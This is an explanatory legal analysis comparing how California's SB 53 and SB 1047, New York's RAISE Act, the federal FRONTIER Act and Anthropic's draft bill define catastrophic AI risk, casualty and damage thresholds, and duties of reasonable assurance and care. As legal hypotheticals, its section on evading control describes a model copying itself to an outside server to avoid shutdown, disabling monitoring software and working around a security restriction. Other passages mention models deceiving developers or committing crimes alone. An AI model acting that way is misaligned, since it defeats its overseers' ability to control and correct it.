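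SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act also exclude "lawful activity of the federal government". If the US military used a frontier model in a lawful cyber operation that caused $2 billion of damage, the risk of that damage would not count. State drafters had a legal reason for this exclusion, since states generally cannot regulate federal operations. The exclusion does not cover foreign governments or state agencies, and it is unclear whether a private contractor working for a federal agency could rely on it. SB 1047's definition of critical harm had no equivalent exclusion.

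The exclusion for models combined with other software would apply if, for example, a hacking program used a frontier model only to format its reports. In SB 53, the exclusion mostly repeats the main definition's requirement of a material contribution. SB 1047's version was more specific. It depended on whether the model had contributed to the other software's *ability* to cause harm, so it would not have covered a model that had written the hacking program, even if the model played no part in the attack.

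### Cyberattacks with and without a human in charge

SB 1047 would have covered a criminal gang's use of a model to find flaws in a power grid's software and attack it, even if the gang chose the city, reviewed the model's work and approved each step. The bill's cyberattack provision included a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" an attack on critical infrastructure.

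SB 53 probably does not cover a cyberattack that a gang carries out using a model. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The law does not specify whose oversight, so the gang's own supervision seems to take the attack outside the definition. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 had included help with any cyberattack, so this gap was introduced late in the bill's passage. New York's original RAISE Act had a similar gap because it did not list cyberattacks separately, and hacking would have counted only as a crime that the model committed with no meaningful human intervention.

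SB 53 covers a broader range of cyberattack targets than SB 1047. SB 1047's cyberattack provision covered only critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on the state's physical or economic security, public health or safety. SB 53 covers an attack on any target, including a retail chain, if the model acts alone and the damage is large enough.

The FRONTIER Act closes much of the gap by adding "cyber weapon" to its weapons route, where human direction makes no difference. The gang's attack would count if the model had given the gang non-public help in developing such a weapon. But the bill does not define the term. Security researchers routinely write small programs that exploit a flaw to prove that it exists, and the same programs could be used as weapons. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) similarly notes that models that find critical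 flaws at large scale can help defenders secure systems but also increase the danger to hospitals and the energy grid.

The public-availability baseline also excludes less for cybersecurity than for CBRN weapons. A previously unknown flaw is not public, so a model that discovers one and shows someone how to exploit it will usually meet this part of the definition. Distinguishing a dangerous model from a useful one then depends on the other parts, such as the scale of the harm and the need for a foreseeable and material risk.

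### Crimes that a model commits on its own

If a model drains thousands of bank accounts on its own, there may be no human criminal to prosecute. Under the bills, the test is therefore whether the conduct would be a crime if a human had done it.

SB 1047 applied that test to any offence in California's Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the original RAISE Act did the same with New York's penal law and, like SB 1047, included soliciting a crime or aiding and abetting one. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act list only murder, assault, extortion and theft, including theft by false pretences (obtaining property by lying).

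SB 53's shorter list of crimes is easier to apply but leaves out serious ones. If a model running a railway recklessly ignored signal faults and 60 people died in a crash, a human in its place might be guilty of manslaughter. SB 1047's wording would have covered that case, but SB 53's list omits manslaughter. It also omits arson, so a model that burned down a billion-dollar factory would fall outside this part of the definition, though the rule on evading control might apply instead.

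The bills also do not explain how a court should assess a model's state of mind, even though whether a killing is murder or an accident depends largely on what the killer intended or knew. A court could imagine a human who had the same information and took the same steps, or it could look for evidence of a goal in the model's records, such as the reasoning it wrote out before acting. These methods could give different results if a model pursued a harmless goal in a way that predictably killed people.

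The later bills also set a higher bar for the model's independence. Under SB 1047 the model had to act with "limited" human oversight, while under the later texts it must act with "no meaningful" oversight or intervention. If an employee approved 500 of a model's actions an hour, mostly without reading them, SB 1047 would clearly have covered those actions. Under SB 53 the developer could argue that the employee had the power to stop the model, and the state would have to show that the approvals were meaningless in practice.

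### Evading control

SB 53 added a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as a route to disaster, which neither SB 1047 nor the original RAISE Act had listed. SB 1047 treated the escape of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) as a reportable incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, but a disaster that followed would have counted as critical harm only if it came about through one of the routes the bill listed.

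The newer wording does not require a crime or a weapon. If a model disables its monitoring software and then causes a fatal accident at a hospital, a prosecutor does not have to decide what offence a human would have committed by doing the same. The wording does still require a foreseeable and material risk of harm on the specified scale, so a model's disobedience alone is not a catastrophic risk.

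None of these texts defines "evading". The word plainly covers a model that secretly copies itself to an outside server to avoid shutdown, and it probably does not cover a model that openly refuses a user's request because the developer's rules forbid it. Other cases are less clear, such as an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) that works around a security restriction blocking its task. The agent has escaped a control, but perhaps without aiming to escape its developer. This counts as evading if the word refers only to what the model does. If the word implies a purpose, the same problem arises as with murder.

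The phrase "developer or user" matters when the two want different things. A criminal user might tell a model to get around the developer's monitoring, in which case the model would be obeying its user but evading its developer. The word "or" suggests that evading either one is enough. When someone copies a model's weights without permission, however, the thief rather than the model has evaded the developer's control.

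### Anthropic's shorter list

As reported, the blocking power in Anthropic's draft would not apply to a model that helped someone make a chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, however strong the evidence. *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (TechSpot, 2026) gives the same list as Stanciuc and adds that the language follows California's. If the drafters also copied California's condition on human oversight, the blocking power would not cover a human-directed cyberattack either.

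The short list is odd because Anthropic had recommended a broader definition. In June, its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposed a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's, which includes all four kinds of CBRN weapon. But its proposed testing duties focused on four risks that Anthropic considered severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development. The blocking power in the October draft matches the first three.

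Automated research and development means AI doing the work of scientists and engineers, including AI researchers. The framework covers it only in key domains where it could speed up or worsen the other three risks, which makes it a possible cause of catastrophe rather than a separate kind. SB 53 does not list it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises most of the October draft but credits it with ways of handling automated AI research and failures of containment. The draft as a whole therefore seems to address more dangers than its blocking power does.

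Anthropic may not regard the list as final. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, as saying that the draft "doesn't include everything we would ultimately like to see passed into law". According to Semafor, Senator Ted Cruz wrote that he was working on legislation to address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". That description omits cyberattacks and loss of control, although the unpublished text may include them.

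### Harms outside the lists

Suppose a model helps terrorists plan a bombing with conventional explosives, and 200 people die. SB 53 does not cover this, because the bomb is not a CBRN weapon, humans directed the attack, and the model did not evade anyone's control. SB 1047 might have covered it under its last category, which included other grave threats to the public "of comparable severity" to the listed harms.

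That clause covered dangers that nobody had thought of in 2024. But developers had to assess their models for critical harms before release, and they could not design a test for a harm that nobody had named. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind, but this phrase referred to severity, so a judge might have accepted a very different harm that was similarly severe. The original RAISE Act, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use closed lists, which give developers clearer notice but need new legislation or a new definition when an unlisted danger appears. Anthropic's framework acknowledges that the set of covered risks may have to change over time, but Hashim objects that under the company's own draft, only Congress could strengthen the rules.

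Even the open-ended clause would not have covered most everyday harms. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, makes this criticism of a federal blueprint that OpenAI published in June 2026 and based partly on the state laws. Khan points out that the blueprint defines safety by a few extreme risks and leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and job losses. Khan considers this defensible, because those extreme risks are the ones that could be catastrophic, but also convenient for developers. The criticism applies less to SB 53, which leaves other laws on ordinary harms in place, than to a federal law that overrides state rules without replacing them.

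Khan's more damaging complaint is that nobody has agreed how to measure the listed dangers. CBRN and cyber capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods, and loss of control has no accepted measurement. Negligence law also relies on a term nobody can measure exactly, "reasonable", but judges usually apply it after an accident, when there is more evidence. SB 53 leaves the tests to developers, so two developers may mean different things by "expert-level". A government that wants to block a model has to persuade a court or the developer that its test is the right one. Khan notes that the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and four years later still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

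## How many deaths and how much damage count as catastrophic

A harm caused in one of the listed ways must also reach a minimum size. The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed in 2024 set the threshold at "mass casualties" or, for cyberattacks and crimes by a model, at least $500 million of damage. New York's original RAISE Act set it at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act set it at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage.

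The bills' thresholds differ more in their legal consequences than in their numbers. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of harm on the stated scale. In SB 53, the threshold mostly determines which risks a large developer has to analyse and write about. It also limits whistleblower protection. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the enacted text, protects certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. An employee who thinks a model might kill 30 people would need some other protection, such as the one for reporting violations of the act. In the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill, the same numbers limit the government's power to block a model.

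### Why 50 people and $1 billion

California's legislators did not explain in SB 53's findings or the committee analyses why they chose these numbers, including the cutoff of more than 50 deaths.

The casualty threshold also changed without explanation. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a draft of SB 53 with a threshold of more than 100 people. By September, the threshold was 50. The committee's September analysis gave the new number and listed thirteen ways lawmakers had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, but did not mention the reduction from 100, which broadened the bill.

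Mowshowitz calls the thresholds a compromise between people worried about AI, who want them lower, and the industry, which wants them higher. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a Canary Institute commentary on the FRONTIER Act, guesses that the Act's thresholds are "as low as they think they can get away with". Either political explanation might account for a number in the middle, but neither explains why it is 50.

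The right threshold depends partly on how the law uses it. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, supported the 2024 bill but suggested that lawmakers might raise its threshold for hazardous capabilities. The author thought the bill would in effect ban the open release of any model above that threshold, which was reasonable only if the threshold was set in the right place. A low threshold is much less restrictive in a disclosure law like SB 53, where it mainly requires developers to write about more risks.

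Inflation will slowly lower SB 53's damage threshold in real terms because it is fixed at $1 billion. SB 1047 would have adjusted its $500 million threshold for inflation every year from 2026. If prices rose by 3 percent a year, SB 53's $1 billion would be worth about $744 million in today's money after ten years.

### Which injuries and losses count

SB 1047 did not define "mass casualties". The word "casualties" usually includes injured people, and emergency services often use "mass casualty incident" for an event that overwhelms the local medical response. A dozen badly hurt people could overwhelm the response in a remote county but not in Los Angeles. A developer assessing a model before release would have had to guess how many casualties a court would require.

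SB 53 replaced the phrase with a combined count of people killed or seriously injured, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries are enough. Summaries often leave out the injuries, and even the committee's September analysis described SB 53's catastrophic risks as those causing "more than 50 deaths". The omission matters because many disasters injure far more people than they kill. SB 53 does not define "serious injury", so a court would have to decide whether the term covers, for example, smoke inhalation that requires a short hospital stay.

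The casualty and dollar tests are separate, so harm under one does not count toward the other. An attack that killed exactly 50 people and destroyed exactly $1 billion of property would fail both. SB 1047 had a different gap because its weapons category had no dollar test. If a radiological device contaminated a port and the clean-up cost $2 billion, but nobody was hurt, the state would have had to rely on the bill's last category, for other grave harms of "comparable severity". Under SB 53, the contamination could qualify as property damage.

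SB 1047 referred only to "damage", which might have included the wages and sales that people lose when a city has no power. SB 53 requires "damage to, or loss of, property", and defines property as tangible or intangible. Intangible property includes patents and bank balances, so a model that emptied bank accounts would cause a loss that counts. It is less clear whether lost production counts. A week-long blackout could cost factories $3 billion in output without damaging any machines, and the developer could argue that little or none of that loss was damage to property.

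The September amendments also excluded any loss in the value of equity. Without that exclusion, an attack that destroyed $100 million of equipment might meet the damage threshold because investors took fright and the victim's market value fell by another $1 billion. Counting both losses would also count some of the damage twice, since a share price partly reflects what the company owns. Stolen shares should still count, because their owner has lost the shares rather than just some of their value.

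### What counts as a single incident

SB 53 counts only harm "arising from a single incident". Grammatically, the phrase could apply only to property damage, which comes just before it, but the Future of Privacy Forum reads the state laws as applying it to deaths and injuries too, which seems the more natural reading.

SB 1047 was broader. Its first version counted damage from "a single incident or multiple related incidents", and the final version covered a "cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* summarised the test as $500 million in damages "from related incidents", or mass casualties. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 was also fairly broad, covering a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but by September the bill covered only a "single incident".

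The deletion matters most for theft, one of the crimes on SB 53's list. If a model acting alone tricked a million people out of $2,000 each, the total loss would be $2 billion. That is clearly a scheme, but a defence lawyer could call it a million separate incidents. The state would reply that it was a single incident because one model carried out one plan.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers had a similar dispute, over much larger sums, about whether two planes hitting two towers counted as one "occurrence" or two. Juries reached different answers under different policy wordings. SB 53 does not define "incident", so a court would have little guidance.

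The rule also excludes separate attacks by unrelated people. If a model helped 20 unrelated attackers kill ten people each, 200 people would die, but no single incident would come near the threshold. A widely available model could plausibly cause harm this way.

The Future of Privacy Forum noticed that the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act left out the words "single incident". Without them, the draft would have covered the 20 attackers, but it apparently put no other limit on which harms to add together, so a thousand unrelated thefts of slightly more than $1 million each could together have counted as a catastrophe. A developer would have had to consider everything its model might do over its lifetime. According to the Canary Institute's commentary, the FRONTIER Act, introduced seven weeks later, has the single-incident rule.

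### Three incidents under each text

Three invented incidents show how much these choices matter:

- With a model's help, a user makes a chemical weapon that seriously injures 60 people and kills nobody.
- A model acting without human oversight attacks five water utilities in a month, exploiting the same software flaw each time and destroying $300 million of equipment at each.
- Another user makes a chemical weapon with a model's help and kills 40 people, with no other injuries.

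The table assumes that each incident meets every other part of the definition.

| Text | Threshold | 60 serious injuries | Five linked attacks, $1.5 billion in total | 40 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | "Mass casualties", or at least $500 million for cyberattacks and crimes | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | At least 100 people or $1 billion | No | Probably | No |
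| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 people or $1 billion, from one incident, scheme or course of conduct | No | Yes | No |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and FRONTIER Act | More than 50 people or $1 billion, from a single incident | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Largely as in SB 53, but without "single incident" | Yes | Probably | No |

The two versions of SB 53 give almost opposite results. The July draft would have covered the water attacks but not the 60 injuries. The enacted law covers the injuries but might not cover the attacks, even though their combined damage exceeds the threshold by $500 million. A lawyer for the state would emphasise the shared flaw and the short period, while the developer's lawyer would point out that there were five victims, each in a different place and on a different date.

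The 40 deaths are below the threshold in every text that sets a number. In California, the developer might not have to report them, because fewer than 51 people were hurt and the duty to report harm from a catastrophic risk might therefore not apply. The other reportable incidents involve unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer. None of these covers a user who asked a chatbot for help and got it. If the model had instead escaped its developer's control and killed one person, the developer would have had to report the incident.

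The FRONTIER Act requires more reports about misbehaving models. According to the Canary Institute's commentary, three of the Act's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm: unauthorised access to weights, deception of the developer and loss of control. Those three would not cover the chemical attack either.

### Forecasting deaths before release

Before a release, the developer or the government has to estimate how likely the model is to contribute to an attack of that size.

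Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2 percent chance that someone will use its model in a serious attack next year. It also thinks such an attack would have a 10 percent chance of causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and a 5 percent chance of causing more than 100. The overall chance of crossing SB 53's threshold is then 2 percent of 10 percent, or 1 in 500, and the chance of crossing the July draft's threshold is 1 in 1,000.

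In this example, halving the casualty threshold doubles the probability. The uncertainty about whether the attack will happen at all is much larger, since another careful developer might put that chance at 0.1 percent or 10 percent. The choice between 50 and 100 people could therefore decide a case after a disaster but would rarely decide one before release, when a court's reading of the requirement that a risk be "material" matters more.

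The threshold is not based on the average number of deaths either. A model with a 1 percent chance of killing 1,000 people, or ten on average, could pose a catastrophic risk, but a model almost certain to kill 40 people in one incident, and no more, would not. This is awkward because the second model would kill about four times as many people on average.

### The dispute over Anthropic's 50-person threshold

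SB 53's numbers attracted much more attention in October 2026, when Politico published Anthropic's draft bill. Stanciuc reported that the draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was both foreseeable and imminent and exceeded the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. Truthdig's *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026) described this as permitting dozens of projected deaths before the government stepped in. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), critics argued that the proposal let technology firms "dictate acceptable body counts and monetise human life".

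Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company had taken the threshold directly from California law. According to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), he also said that the threshold would not absolve companies of liability or prevent the government from using its other tools. In *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026), the technology adviser Mark Neely argued more generally that a threshold for blocking a release does not mean that smaller harms are acceptable.

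Neely is right about that, and "free kills" is misleading. The number limits one power to act in advance. It does not make killing 40 people legal, and victims' families could still sue. Even Civic Shout's petition against the draft, *Tell Congress*, acknowledges that the threshold concerns predicted harm and not actual deaths. The charge of monetising life is also weak. The two tests are alternatives, so nobody applying them has to convert a death into dollars, even though dividing $1 billion by 50 people gives $20 million a person.

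Cimino's appeal to California law is less convincing, because SB 53 uses the threshold for a different purpose. In California, a developer whose model falls below the threshold mainly avoids some paperwork. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could not use the new blocking power against such a model. Stanciuc reported that the draft would also bar any other agency or official from suspending a model, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the government's other tools would be unaffected. Cimino did say that national security powers and export controls would remain.

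Civic Shout compares the draft to letting pharmaceutical companies decide how many people a drug must harm before regulators can stop it. Part of this objection is about who writes the rule, a concern shared by Neely, who thinks companies drafting their own regulation tend to set standards they can meet. In this case, though, California's legislators had chosen the numbers a year earlier. The comparison is a better argument against having any fixed number. Drug regulators generally weigh a medicine's harms against its benefits, so they can withdraw a cold remedy that kills five people and keep a cancer drug that kills more.

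The same objection applies to the FRONTIER Act, which many of the draft's critics preferred. According to the Canary Institute's commentary, the Act's emergency power also depends on a catastrophic risk, with the same 50-person threshold. Mowshowitz accepts that complaints about the thresholds were just as valid before Anthropic's draft leaked. He argues that the balance of power has since shifted against the industry, partly because lawmakers now have real examples, such as a July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

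Cimino conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". Lowering the number alone, for example from 50 people to ten, might not make a dangerous model much easier to block. Officials would also have to show that the threat was imminent and that nothing else could prevent the catastrophe, according to Novara Media.

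## What reasonable assurance and reasonable care require

A definition of catastrophe specifies what a developer must prevent, but not how hard it must try or how sure it must be of success. California's legislators set that standard in three different ways while they worked on SB 1047 in 2024. The February text required a developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability, meaning the ability to enable one of the listed mass harms. The June text required it to "provide reasonable assurance" of this. The version they passed in August required it to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

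The first two phrases concern what a developer can justifiably believe about its model, while the third concerns how the developer behaves. If a company spends six months on the best available tests and still can't tell whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon, it has probably taken reasonable care in testing, but it can't give reasonable assurance that the model is harmless.

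### How SB 1047's standard changed

In the text that the California Legislature published in February, "reasonably exclude the possibility" was the test for an exemption. A developer that could meet it made a "positive safety determination", certified its reasons under penalty of perjury and was then exempt from most other duties. The determination did not count if the developer had overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk. A risk was foreseeable if the developer of a comparable model or an official standards body had identified it by the time of release. This is more concrete than the usual test in negligence law, but the clause did not require the other developer to have published its finding, so a company could have been at fault for missing a danger that only a rival knew about.

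The bill used the phrase "reasonable assurance" from the start, but in a different place. A developer that could not make the determination had to write a safety protocol that provided reasonable assurance either that the company would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would prevent critical harms.

In April, the California Legislature renamed the positive safety determination the "limited duty exemption". *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a copy of the amended text, shows that the test itself did not change. On 5 June, the legislature changed the test to require a developer to provide reasonable assurance that its model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. It also added a one-line definition stating that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

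Two weeks later an Assembly committee abolished the exemption but kept reasonable assurance as the standard for the protocol. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) sets out the new version, in which the protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was easier to be sure of. If a court treated a 1-in-1,000 chance of critical harm as the highest reasonable risk, the developer would have needed high confidence that the true chance was below 1 in 1,000, not that it was zero.

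The August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout.

| Stage | February 2024 | June 2024, after the committee's amendments | August 2024, as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, or take the steps below | "Reasonable assurance" that the developer will not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm | "Reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model |
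| Before training | Secure the model, be able to shut it down, follow official guidance and industry best practice, write a protocol that names specific tests | Secure the model, be able to shut it down, write a protocol that names specific tests | Secure the model, be able to shut it down, write a protocol with a testing procedure and publish a redacted copy |
| Before release | Test the model and add reasonable safeguards if it does not pass; "refrain" from release if an unreasonable risk remains | Assess the model and add reasonable safeguards; no release at an unreasonable risk; from 2028, obtain an auditor's certificate | Assess the model, keep records that let others repeat the tests, take reasonable care over safeguards; no release at an unreasonable risk |
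| Every year | Review the protocol and certify compliance to a new state agency | Review the protocol and certify compliance to the agency | Review the protocol and safeguards, send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor |

The routine duties grew as the standard became less strict. Under the February version, a developer whose model passed the test could skip nearly everything in the table, but by August every developer of a covered model had to do all of it. The California Legislature's final text would also have required a senior officer to sign a yearly assessment of the risk that following the protocol might not be enough to prevent a critical harm.

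The August bill kept the flat ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The ban applied even if the developer had done everything a careful company would do.

### Reasonable assurance in auditing and securities law

The phrase "reasonable assurance" is a term of art in auditing. An auditor cannot check every transaction a company makes, so it promises something short of certainty. PCAOB's *AS 1015*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States, puts it this way: "Although not absolute assurance, reasonable assurance is a high level of assurance." It gives two reasons why absolute assurance is out of reach, the nature of audit evidence and the characteristics of fraud. (People who falsify accounts also tend to falsify the documents that would expose them.)

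The PCAOB has since replaced that standard with *AS 1000*, under which an auditor's first objective is to obtain reasonable assurance about whether the accounts are free of material misstatement. The board reaffirmed this principle while rewriting its rules, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024). By coincidence, the notice appeared on 11 June 2024, six days after California's legislators made "reasonable assurance" the test for SB 1047's exemption.

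*The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the Securities and Exchange Commission, says that auditors must plan and perform the audit to obtain reasonable assurance and must also exercise due professional care. According to the PCAOB, exercising care "allows the auditor to obtain reasonable assurance", so care is the method and assurance the result. California's SB 1047 required reasonable assurance in its June version but only reasonable care in its August version.

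Securities law defines reasonable assurance more loosely. The Securities Exchange Act requires listed companies to keep internal accounting controls that give "reasonable assurances" that, for example, staff carry out transactions only with management's authorisation. It defines the phrase as the degree of assurance that "would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs". A prudent official stops checking when more checks would cost more than they are worth, so this version of reasonable assurance is close to reasonable care.

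SB 1047 adopted neither definition. It stated only what reasonable assurance was not, and a court could have read the June text either way. The auditor's definition would have required high confidence, while the securities definition would have required as much confidence as a sensible manager would pay for, which might be much less.

The auditor's meaning of "reasonable assurance" also fits a frontier model poorly. An audit covers a finite set of past transactions, and the profession has spent decades working out how many to sample. An AI developer would have been giving assurance about its own product, and about what strangers might do with it in the future. An auditor's level of confidence may not be high enough for that. The standards set no percentage, but textbook examples often use 95 percent. The remaining one-in-twenty doubt is tolerable for a set of accounts but alarming when the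 question is whether a model helps people make weapons.

### Reasonable care in negligence law

Negligence is the part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that deals with carelessness. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quotes California's existing rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause by "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or themselves. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (one of the bill's sponsors), gives an equivalent definition for the bill, describing reasonable care as "the care that a reasonable person would have taken in that situation".

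The standard is objective, so a developer that sincerely thought its model was harmless would still fall short if a careful company would have tested it first. Greater danger also requires greater care, so a firm that transports explosives must take more care than one that transports bricks. But a developer can meet the standard even if its model causes harm, because reasonable care does not prevent every accident.

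The August text listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- how good its safety protocol was
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol
- how the protocol and its implementation compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented and managed the risk of critical harm.

The February bill would have required a proposed state agency to draft jury instructions that took account of much the same factors, for use in lawsuits by people injured by a hazardous capability. The August version wrote the factors into the statutory text.

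All four were "relevant but not conclusive", which matters most for the comparison with rivals. Otherwise, if every leading company skipped a test, each could defend itself by pointing to the rest. American courts have rejected that defence since at least 1932, when the appeals judge Learned Hand decided the *T.J. Hooper* case. The tugs in that case had no working radios, so their crews missed warnings of a storm that sank the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a cheap and useful precaution.

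### The Hand formula

Hand also wrote the best-known account of how much care is enough. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore. The court had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone on board. Under Hand's test, someone who skips a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the size of the resulting loss.

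An AI developer might take the precaution of hiring outside specialists to look for ways a model could help with a biological attack, and then fixing what they find. Suppose this costs $20 million, including the cost of delay, and an attack would kill 1,000 people. At $10 million a life, roughly the scale of figure US regulators use, the loss L is $10 billion. For simplicity, this example assumes the precaution would certainly prevent the attack.

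If the chance of an attack is 1 percent, P × L is $100 million, five times the cost of the precaution, so reasonable care requires it. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, P × L is only $1 million, and the developer can skip the precaution without being negligent. P × L equals the cost of the precaution when the chance is 1 in 500.

Most precautions reduce a risk without eliminating it. If this one lowered the chance of an attack from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, it would reduce the expected harm by 0.4 percent of $10 billion, or $40 million, and the developer would still have a duty to take it.

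There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so honest estimates of P, the probability of harm, could differ by a factor of 100. After a disaster, the victims' expert might testify that P was 1 percent and the developer's expert that it was 1 in 10,000. The formula alone would not then settle whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

Being unsure which figure is right does not help the developer, though. If it thinks the two are equally likely, its overall estimate is their average, about 0.5 percent. P × L is then about $50 million, so the developer owes the precaution. It should also be willing to pay $1 million for a test that would reveal the true figure, because half the time the test would show that it could safely save $20 million. This is a good argument for the last item on SB 1047's list, the rigour of the developer's investigation, since a court can find out whether the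 developer tried to learn the true probability even if the probability itself remains unknown.

Juries rarely do this arithmetic. Judges usually ask them only what a reasonably careful person would have done, and many jurors would recoil from a company that had put a dollar value on the deaths in advance. The formula is more useful for identifying what the parties disagree about, which in AI cases will nearly always be P, the probability of harm.

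### Anthropic's letters and enforcement before harm

Calvin attributed the August amendments to conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers. The stated reason for changing the standard was that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. Of the companies involved, Anthropic made the most detailed case for changes, in two letters.

The first letter, dated 23 July, went to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood but offered to support it if legislators accepted a list of amendments. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement". The bill required tests good enough to give reasonable assurance that a model would not cause a catastrophe, and the state could sue for large penalties over an inadequate protocol even if nobody had been harmed.

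Under the California Legislature's June text, starting in 2026, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the first penalty could reach $10 million. The text allowed injunctions only after harm or an imminent threat, but put no such condition on the penalties.

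Anthropic objected that nobody yet knew what good practice was. Its leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months drafting the company's own safety framework, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. A state agency with no experience of building frontier models would probably do worse, the company argued. It might misjudge which measures worked and lock the whole industry into the wrong ones.

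Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Each developer would have to publish a safety protocol, but could decide what went into it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a developer failed to write, publish or implement a protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a substandard protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if a criminal had also played a part. A court would consider the protocol's quality when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

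The legislators accepted much of this. They abolished the proposed agency, added the list of considerations and moved the duty to record specific tests from before training to before release. They also reversed the enforcement rules, so that the main penalty required actual harm or an imminent threat and injunctions no longer had an express condition. Calvin pointed out that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongs that threaten irreparable injury, so injunctions would still have been hard to obtain.

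Anthropic (2024) wrote again on 21 August, this time to Governor Newsom. It put the new bill about halfway between the old one and its own proposal, and thought the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still saw a "vector for overreach" in the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before any harm. It also worried about the auditors, who would have to measure compliance with every part of the bill, including the vague duty of reasonable care. Other requests had failed. For instance, the company had wanted 15 days to report a safety incident, and the bill still allowed only 72 hours. (SB 53 later adopted the 15-day limit for most incidents.)

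Anthropic's August letter suggested that detailed rules might make more sense once best practices had settled, "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years". The two-year mark was August 2026.

### Whether judging care after a catastrophe is too late

The disagreement over Anthropic's proposal was about when to enforce a law. The obvious objection to the proposal is that a lawsuit cannot undo a mass killing. The Senate Judiciary Committee and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection both quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that waiting for concrete harm before regulating frontier AI would almost certainly mean regulating too late. But that warning was about when to pass a law, and Anthropic also wanted one.

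Deterrence works in advance if a company expects to pay for the harm it causes, but a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose the chance of an attack in the earlier example is 0.3 percent. The expected loss to the public is then $30 million (0.3 percent of $10 billion), so the $20 million precaution is worth taking. But a developer worth only $5 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $15 million, and it would skip the precaution if it cared only about money. The gap between the public's expected loss and the developer's widens as the disaster gets bigger, so liability is weakest against the harms these bills are about. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, and Anthropic's August letter mentioned regulating insurance as one option.

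Liability also does little to change the behaviour of a developer that doubts the danger exists. Anthropic counted this as an advantage, since honest sceptics could ignore risks they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril". If the sceptics were wrong, however, most of the harm would fall on other people.

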